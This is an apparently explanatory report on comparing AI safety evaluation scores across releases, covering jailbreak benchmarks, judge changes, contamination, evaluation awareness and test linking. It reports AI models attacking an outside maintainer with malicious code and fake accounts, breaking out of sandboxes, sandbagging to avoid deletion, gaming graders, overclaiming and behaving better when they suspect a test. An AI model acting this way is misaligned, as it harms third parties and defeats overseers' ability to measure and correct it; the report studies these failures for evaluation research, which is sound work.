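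A model's score can rise even if its developer hasn't weakened its safety training. In *JailMeter* (2026), a study of jailbreak methods, some small models resisted complicated attacks better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the instructions. A more capable successor may likewise complete a harmful task that its predecessor would have failed. This makes the new model more dangerous, but the score alone doesn't show whether it has become more willing to carry out harmful tasks or only more capable of doing so.

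### Which version did the evaluators test?

A company that wants results before a launch may have to begin testing while it is still training or adjusting the model. Unless it repeats the tests on the final version, the scores describe a version that nobody outside the company will use.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared testing at eight companies in late 2025. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It did not report this for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Those four may have done the same, but readers can't assume that their scores come from the released version.

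Evaluators can also test one release before the company adds safeguards and the next release after. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both scores for each model. The score without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the model, and the score with safeguards shows how well they work. When the researchers reviewed company reports in July 2025, OpenAI had published both scores for its o1 model. Anthropic had published only scores without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only scores with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

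Bowen and colleagues tested four models, all now old, to show why both dangerous knowledge and compliance with harmful requests matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75% right. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous.

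Switching between scores measured with and without safeguards can create a false trend. Suppose a company's first model completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards. Its next model completes 60% without safeguards and 9% with them. If the company publishes 40% for the first model and 9% for the second, it appears to have made great progress, even though the underlying model has become more dangerous and the first model's score with safeguards is unknown.

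### When the judge changes

A company could release exactly the same model twice and get different scores because the judge had changed in between. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) documented this problem in Perspective, an online tool that many researchers used to rate the toxicity of text. Its operators retrained it from time to time, often without telling users.

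In February 2023, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

The update also affected HELM, a leaderboard that had been running for about six months. HELM had scored each model's outputs when it added the model, so its toxicity ranking could combine results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023. Thirteen models got new scores on the main toxicity measure, which led to 24 changes in the ranking because a model can move when other models' scores change. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd.

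Researchers who proposed new ways of reducing toxicity often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and ran only their own outputs through Perspective. Perspective's current version usually gave lower toxicity scores than earlier versions, so the new methods had an unfair advantage. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend using the same version of Perspective to rescore all the text in a comparison, which is possible only if someone has kept the old outputs.

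Language model judges cause the same problem when a company updates or withdraws them. Franco replaced a panel of three judge models with one of five and used the new panel to review the apparent successes against each of the three Anthropic models, which made the final verdicts consistent. But the panel reviewed only responses that an earlier scorer had flagged, and Franco had changed that scorer between rounds for one type of attack.

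Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if the same judge rates a model before and after an update, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The biases cancel out only if the judge's error rates stay the same. An update that changes the model's style could alter those rates, just as they can differ between two unrelated models.

Evaluators can also change what counts as success. Mitra's first analysis counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. The revised version also requires harmful content, which lowered all the attack success rates but left the third Gemma generation the most vulnerable and the fourth the least. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated plain requests several times and reports an apparent success rate of 100% when checking only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers.

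### Old attacks and stronger attackers

Published attacks tend to succeed less often on newer models. *JailMeter* tested 11 attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that success rates generally fell with each newer release. Franco found that fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or framing it as an encyclopedia article, almost never worked on the two models they were tried on, but attacks that adapted to the model's replies still worked.

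The decline may mean that developers have made their models more robust in general, or that they have trained them to recognise well-known attacks. Attacks found on one Gemma generation rarely produced harmful content when Mitra replayed them against the others, even when the attacks were newer than the model. An attack's failure on a model it was not designed for is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. A developer who reruns last year's successful attacks on this year's model will probably get a reassuring score whether or not the model is more robust.

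The alternative is to search for new attacks on each release, but the attacker then improves too. Franco used a language model to write the attacks and replaced it before testing Fable 5.1, because it was no longer the strongest available. The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 therefore reflects a change of attacker as well as a change of target. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

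| | Last year's attacker | This year's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 10% | 18% |
| New release | 6% | 12% |

The new release is safer against both attackers. But if the developer tests each release with the best attacker available at the time, it will publish 10% for the old release and 12% for the new one, which makes the new one look less safe. Retesting the old release with the new attacker would show the improvement, if the old release is still available.

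Attempt budgets cause a similar problem, because evaluators can run more attempts as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the chance that a single attempt succeeds halves from 2% to 1%, and the evaluators increase the number of attempts per goal from 10 to 100. If the attempts are independent, the attack success rate rises from 18% to 63%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can also change which attack ranks as more dangerous, as it did for two methods in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

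### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets close to the best possible score, which makes further progress hard to see. Suppose a test has 200 prompts and a developer reduces a model's true failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. The old model would have a 37% chance of passing every prompt and the new one an 82% chance, so both could easily score 100% despite the fivefold improvement.

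Most safety tests are likely to become outdated. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 covered only risks defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Only 33 searched for new forms of known risks.

Security benchmarks age especially fast, according to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). A test built from known software flaws gets easier as people publish explanations of the flaws, which models may then see in training, and it leaves out newer kinds of flaws. The paper notes that security specialists used some intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. It proposes updating benchmarks like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Evaluators would keep a stable set of tasks for comparisons over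 time and add a changing set of recent ones.

Changing a test's contents keeps it relevant but makes its scores harder to compare across versions. MLCommons has revised its jailbreak benchmark from version 0.5 to 0.7 to 1.0, and it plans a version 1.1. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Those two figures can be compared fairly because they come from the same version. If the increase of 7.57 percentage points differs from the increase in version 0.5, the difference could come from the models, the attacks or the new method.

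The problem is clearest in capability tests, because models have improved at them so quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 3,000 expert questions as the "final" academic test of its kind, and the best models scored below 10%. Its makers have since removed some of the original questions and replaced a portion of them, and the current version has 2,500, according to Scale Labs. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

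HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). This score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's, which is 6 points higher, because the questions differ and the use of tools may too.

Removing bad questions can also raise the score of an unchanged model. Suppose a model answers 1,500 of 2,500 questions correctly, or 60%. The test's makers then remove 500 faulty questions, only 50 of which had been marked correct for the model. Its score is now 1,450 out of 2,000, or 72.5%. The new score is probably more valid, but the 12.5-point rise is not evidence of progress.

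METR also tests capability, but it has had to replace its tests for a different reason. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If a model completes nearly all the tasks in a set, the results put almost no upper limit on its horizon. In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Changing the tasks can affect a model's estimate as well as the range of horizons the test can measure, so METR's figures from different task sets must be linked before they can be read as a single trend.

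### How long does a score stay current?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three levels of testing and how long each takes. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Tests that add manual work, such as new attack strategies and some expert probing, take one to two weeks. The most intensive evaluations, which can include studies of how much a model helps people, may take several weeks.

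Suppose a company updates its model every eight weeks, and outside evaluators need six weeks from each release to test it and publish. Their results will describe the current version for only two weeks out of every eight. Early access would help, but the company might change the model between the test and the release.

Academic research is slower. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in October 2025 and published in April 2026, even though they had found that a model's behaviour could reverse within two months under the same name. The newest model Franco tested was Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 was out by November 2026. Such studies are still useful evidence of how models change and which tests work, but a buyer can't use their results as current safety scores.

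Capabilities also advance quickly between releases. METR estimates that the time horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. A reassuring capability score for last winter's best model is therefore weak evidence about today's best model.

The score of one fixed snapshot stays current for longer, but it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The AI Security Institute suggests retesting after significant updates and after changes such as new tools, specialised fine-tuning or longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also lists outside developments as reasons to retest, including new agent software and newly discovered ways around safeguards.

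A fixed expiry date would therefore be too late for some scores and needlessly early for others. Developers could instead state which events invalidate a score, and run a quick automated test after every update to decide whether a longer evaluation is necessary. The AI Security Institute uses its levels of testing this way, moving to more intensive tests when the quick ones produce concerning or surprising results. But it says that its quick tests have low accuracy, and that how well they can substitute for the longer ones is an open question.

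## Does being tested change the result?

A score can be recent, repeatable and reproducible but still mislead if the test changes the behaviour it measures. People may try to raise the score instead of improving safety, or a model may recognise the test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Running the test again would not reveal either problem.

### Closing bugs before noon

*Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, a note on software security, describes a development organisation whose management counted open bug reports every Friday at noon. Product managers closed their bugs at about 11 a.m. and reopened them in the afternoon. Anyone who ran the report at noon would have got the same count, but that count reflected when managers closed their bugs more than the state of the software.

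Other metrics allow subtler abuse. A developer judged on how quickly they fix bugs can reclassify a flaw as "not a bug", or fix only the exact case somebody reported. For example, if pressing Ctrl-X crashes a program because it doesn't check its input properly, the developer can add a check for Ctrl-X and leave the underlying fault in place.

AI developers could similarly train a model to refuse only the exact wording of a published jailbreak, or search less hard for failures before a release.

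The note recommends combining several measures, so that gaming one shows up in another. For example, a company can count both the patches it releases on the promised date and the patches it has to reissue because the first version was faulty. An AI evaluator can likewise measure both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones. For the Ctrl-X problem, the note suggests tracking whether fixed bugs have to be reopened. Similarly, an AI evaluator could try reworded versions of an attack after the developer reports fixing the original.

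### Training on the test

A test is contaminated if its items, or close copies, are in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people publish and discuss benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores. A chatbot trained on thousands of multiple-choice safety questions may do well on new ones without being any safer in conversation.

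Suppose a model has memorised the right response to a share c of the items and passes the others at its true rate, p. Then

expected score = c + (1 − c) × p

If the true refusal rate is 80% and the model has memorised 30% of the items, the test will give 86%.

Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they usually have to infer contamination from scores, for example by comparing scores on public items with scores on similar new ones. Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of 200 public harmful requests but only 90% of 200 new ones. The 8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the new requests might be harder to recognise as harmful. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the public set came out. If the older model refuses both sets equally often, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

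Models may also learn from descriptions of tests, not just from the test questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work from the same year by Deckenbach and colleagues, which suggests that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because a model could have read about what such tests usually look like.

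### Hidden test sets

In August 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, organisations can submit private datasets and tasks, and developers can submit models. NIST supplies common scoring methods and keeps the data out of training. AITE's first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet produce AI safety scores, but the same design could be used for them.

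A hidden test set prevents accidental contamination and makes deliberate contamination harder, but it doesn't rule out either permanently. When evaluators test a model through its developer's own service, the developer's servers receive every question. Even without reading the questions, a developer who submits 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best has partly fitted the model to them. The organiser can reduce this problem by limiting submissions and replacing questions regularly.

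Keeping test items secret reduces outside scrutiny. An organiser could restore some of it by publishing a random sample of the items after each round and retiring them from official scoring. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the whole set from the sample. The retired items would also help check later models, because a model that scores much higher on them than on the items still hidden may have trained on them.

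### How often models suspect a test

Hidden questions don't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, though this is weaker than concluding that it was in a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

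Other companies' models recognise tests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96% because the tests and definitions differ.

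A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on the model's own statements would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths, when it had risen.

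Researchers have two main ways to look for unstated awareness. They can ask the model afterwards what the task was for, although the question may prompt the suspicion. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. An AUROC of 0.7 means that, given one random prompt of each kind, the probe would rank the evaluation prompt higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But evaluation prompts may also differ from deployment prompts in topic or style, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model believes it is being tested.

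Written reasoning may become a less useful guide. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are also better at keeping content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. AISI has not measured how often they do so in real use.

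### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Anthropic's sandbox results show why a model's awareness of being tested matters for interpreting its score. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, to see whether its models would go beyond it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

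The newer models may have behaved well because training made them more likely to stay within limits, or because they had become better at spotting artificial situations. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition the second explanation would need. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r its misbehaviour rate in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The score is then

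misbehaviour rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Suppose Mythos 5 never recognised the test, so its u was 39%, and Mythos 5.2 has the same u but never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Mythos 5.2 would then have to recognise the test in about 92% of scenarios to score 3.1%. AISI's 96% isn't directly comparable with that figure, because it comes from another test and includes runs in which the model only considered the possibility that it was being tested. But it does show that recognition may be common enough to explain the drop.

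Anthropic's result and a different sandbox result from AISI can both be right, because Anthropic's figure is a misbehaviour rate, while AISI's is closer to a capability score. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

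### The same question after a real incident

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

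AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether they would make similar attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the explanation that appeared most often in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking |
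|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mainly held back because the attack looked difficult. It might do worse in a scenario where attacking is easier.

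Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the later releases. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later models showed much more evaluation awareness on both measures, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether better alignment or greater awareness explains the fall. Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

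The newer models mostly gave the reason that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which slightly supports Anthropic's explanation. But a model that suspected an alignment test might give the same reason.

### Changing what the model believes

A model may have a low misbehaviour rate because training has made it better behaved or because it recognises the test. Researchers can separate these explanations by weakening the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The rate should stay low if training explains it and rise if recognition does.

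The easiest way to check whether being tested changes the result is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
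|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's cheating rate was 23 points lower without the sentence and 46 points lower with it. An evaluator whose prompts make the purpose obvious would therefore measure about twice the improvement. Even the 23-point drop may be partly due to Fable 5.2 recognizing the test, since it could have suspected one without the sentence. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single honeypot.

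Across the whole honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with unintended flaws, it exploited them. It seemed to peralice to lie, overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. This pattern would appear if Fable 5.2 recognised honeypots, but also if its developer had trained it on many similar ones, which would be closer to contamination.

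OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

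Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. This may explain why peralice's single sentence, which stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. But the models and tasks were different, so the two experiments may disagree for other reasons.

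Another method, called steering, changes the model's internal activations while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them. When it suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned a test much less often but misbehaved more. This is fairly direct evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

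Suppressing a feature may also disrupt something else the model needs in order to behave well. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. Results from one model also may not apply to others. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. The same paper describes a way to check methods for detecting unstated awareness. The researchers trained a model to produce a marker when it infers that it is being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning, so they could compare a method's results with a known answer.

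### When suspicion makes no difference

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would have otherwise. Fable 5.1 barely changed its behaviour when peralice told it about the benchmark, so a high rate of test awareness doesn't by itself show that a score is wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar when they varied how real the July attack appeared. They took the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the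 researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Some kinds of suspicion may increase misbehaviour. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt, while one that thinks somebody is testing its alignment may become more careful. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, but it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The test could therefore overstate how often it would misbehave in a real environment. Evaluators should record these two beliefs separately, because they may have opposite effects and a single awareness rate combines them.

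Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 called the real people it was attacking "personas", so a model that believes a situation is fake can still do harm. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the only reason it behaved well.

In dangerous-capability tests, a model could make itself look safer by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Cheating instead inflates these scores. In a cyber test that was accidentally impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. AISI treats its counts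 of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

### Why rising awareness distorts a trend

If models recognised tests equally often from one release to the next, scores could understate misbehaviour but still show whether models were improving. In this invented example, three releases each misbehave in 40% of the runs they don't recognise as tests and in none of the runs they do.

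| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate when unaware | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Score if awareness is always 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Score if awareness is 10%, 50% and 90% | 36% | 20% | 4% |

With constant awareness, every score is half the unaware rate, but the trend is flat, as it should be. If a later release halved its unaware rate to 20%, its score would also halve, to 10%. With rising awareness, the score falls by almost nine tenths even though the models haven't improved.

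The size of this bias depends on how often models suspect a test in ordinary use. A model that is equally suspicious in tests and in ordinary use, and reacts the same way in both, would have a representative score. Models do sometimes mention tests in real use. In a discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one contributor says that tool errors and unexpected file changes seem to trigger such remarks, and that they are less common in some simulations than in real deployment. Evaluators therefore need to track the difference in awareness between the test and ordinary use.

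Evaluators can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which the model was suspicious. If a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, only about four in every hundred are left. Even if it behaves well in all four, the 95% upper confidence bound on its misbehaviour rate in such runs is 53%. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 such runs, all without misbehaviour, which means about 1,475 runs in total. The remaining runs may also be unusual, since they are the ones that gave the model no reason for suspicion.

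### Tests based on real use

Developers can make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one way to do this. The company removes identifying details from recent conversations, keeps the earlier part of each and has the new model continue from there. This should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The method also samples requests that people actually make rather than ones an evaluator thought of.

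Replay works less well for agents, because the developer has to imitate the tools and websites they use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July attack because it recognised the simulation too often. A replay also starts with conversations from an earlier model, so it may miss problems that appear only when users rely on the new model in new ways.

Data from deployment is the best check on any of these methods. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that researchers need it even to confirm that a probe for evaluation awareness distinguishes tests from real use. But users' conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them. Outsiders usually have to rely on a developer's own comparison of its models' behaviour in tests and in use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made.

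## Can scores from different releases be put on one scale?

Evaluators have to replace tests that have become too easy, leaked into training data or fallen behind new attacks. If one release fails 12% of the old test and a later one fails 20% of the new test, nobody can tell which is safer without knowing how the two tests relate.

Examination boards face a similar problem because each year's candidates take a different test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that the boards link tests through anchors, usually questions or candidates that both tests share. People can rarely answer every question on every test, but a language model can take both tests in full, and taking the first doesn't affect its answers on the second unless somebody trains it on the first. Linking should therefore be easier for AI than for people, as long as the old models still exist.

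### Ways to link two tests

| Method | What evaluators do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun old models | Give earlier releases the new test | The old snapshots still run as they did before |
| Keep anchor items | Put some old items in the new test | The items work the same way for old and new models, and nobody has trained on them |
| Keep a reference model | Report each score relative to one unchanged model | The relation between two models doesn't depend on the test |
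| Rescore stored outputs | Apply the new judge to old responses | Only the judge has changed, and it is equally accurate on old and new responses |
| Equate statistically | Convert scores with a fitted formula | The formula holds for the models that took only one test |

Rerunning old models on the new test is the most direct method. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test built from records of training exercises in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader. Anthropic asked its models to summarise the work, to see whether they would disclose the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them in 96.2% of cases, Opus 5.5 at a similar rate, and the other Claude models less often. These scores can be compared without a conversion formula because the older models took the same test. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn safety tests for Claude Sonnet 5, and reported performance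 comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. That comparison is sound only if Anthropic ran the updated tests on Sonnet 4.6 too.

When evaluators link two releases through a reference model, the result depends on how they compare other models with it. Suppose the reference fails 10% of the old test and 90% of a much harder one, and a new model fails 5% of the old test. The new model should fail 45% of the harder test if the ratio of their failure rates stays the same, but 81% if the ratio of their odds of failure does. MLCommons' AILuminate grades use the ratio of failure rates, which can't stay the same across tests of very different difficulty because no model can fail more than 100% of the items.

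Evaluators can rescore an old release with a new judge if they kept its responses, as HELM had when Perspective changed. Suppose the old judge flagged 10% of the old release's responses and the new judge flags 8% of the new release's. If the new judge flags 6% of the old release's stored responses, the new release did worse, even though the original scores suggested an improvement. Rescoring cannot show how a withdrawn model would have answered prompts it was never sent.

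### Equating with the one-parameter model

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, relates each result to a property of the test-taker and a property of the item. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, can describe safety failures like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = t − r

Here p is the probability that a model fails an item, t is the model's tendency to fail, and r is the item's resistance, or how hard it is to make models fail on it. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of failure. At a failure rate of 20%, the odds are 0.25, or one failure for every four passes. The mixed models that NIST uses to estimate question difficulty have nearly the same form.

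The following invented example treats each test as if all its items had the same resistance.

| | Old test: failure rate | Old test: log-odds | New test: failure rate | New test: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | −1.992 | 30% | −0.847 |
| Model B | not tested | | 20% | −1.386 |

A reader who compares the two models' first published scores will think that B is worse than A, since 20% is more than 12%. But A's log-odds rose by about 1.15 between the tests. A itself hadn't changed, so its t was the same, and the new test's resistance must be lower by 1.15. Subtracting the shift from B's log-odds gives

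−1.386 − 1.145 = −2.531

which corresponds to a failure rate of 1 / (1 + e^2.531), or about 7%. B would therefore have failed about 7% of the old test, compared with A's 12%.

An evaluator can judge whether B is safer than A without the formula, because both models have scores on the new test and B's failure rate is lower. The formula is useful for comparing B with a model C that the developer withdrew before the new test existed. If C failed 9% of the old test, B's estimated 7.4% on that test suggests that B is slightly safer.

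That conclusion is much less certain than it looks. Suppose each test had 400 prompts and each model answered each prompt once. Counting only B's sampling error, the 95% interval for its rate on the old test is 5.9% to 9.2%. But the shift of 1.15 is also estimated from two samples, and including its error widens the interval to between 4.9% and 11.0%. C's 9% is well inside that range. This is a standard problem in human testing. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) discusses tests whose questions keep changing, such as the Duolingo English Test. It carries the uncertainty of each link into the later estimates instead of treating the link as exact.

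### What breaks the link

An evaluator with only one anchor model can't tell whether the shift is the same for other models. Suppose a second anchor, D, also failed 12% of the old test but only 20% of the new one, perhaps because its developer had trained it against the new kind of attack. D's shift would be 0.61, compared with 1.15 for A, and applying it to B would give 12% on the old test instead of 7%. The evaluator could then see that the tests don't differ by a constant amount, which the calculation from A alone would have hidden while looking just as precise.

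Training on the anchor items causes a different error. Suppose a model would fail 12% of the anchor items if it had never seen them, but its developer has trained it on them and it fails only 4%. It also fails 20% of the new items. The model looks safer than it is, and the difference in difficulty between the new items and the anchors is overstated, with a shift of 1.79 instead of 0.61. Later models then look too safe as well. If one fails 20% of the new items, the link will convert that to 4% on the anchor items, when the right figure is 12%. Evaluators can reduce this risk with the usual precautions against contamination, such as keeping the anchor items private.

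An item can also favour one developer's models even if no model was trained on that item. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) screens for it by estimating how much easier each item is for one family of models than their overall performance would predict, then selecting items with small differences. It selects the items using results from half of the developers and scores the other half's models on them, so a developer's results never affect which items its own models are scored on. The paper uses the selected items to check rankings, not to link tests, but evaluators could screen anchor items the same way.

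### Stitching capability benchmarks together

The largest applications of linking concern capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They fitted this formula, in which σ turns log-odds back into a proportion:

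score = σ[slope × (capability − difficulty)]

Ho and colleagues' method gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope, which the one-parameter model lacks, shows how sharply scores rise with capability. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two AI models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of other models connects their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer scores to strengthen these connections.

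The data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version, instead fixes the scores of two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives these as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

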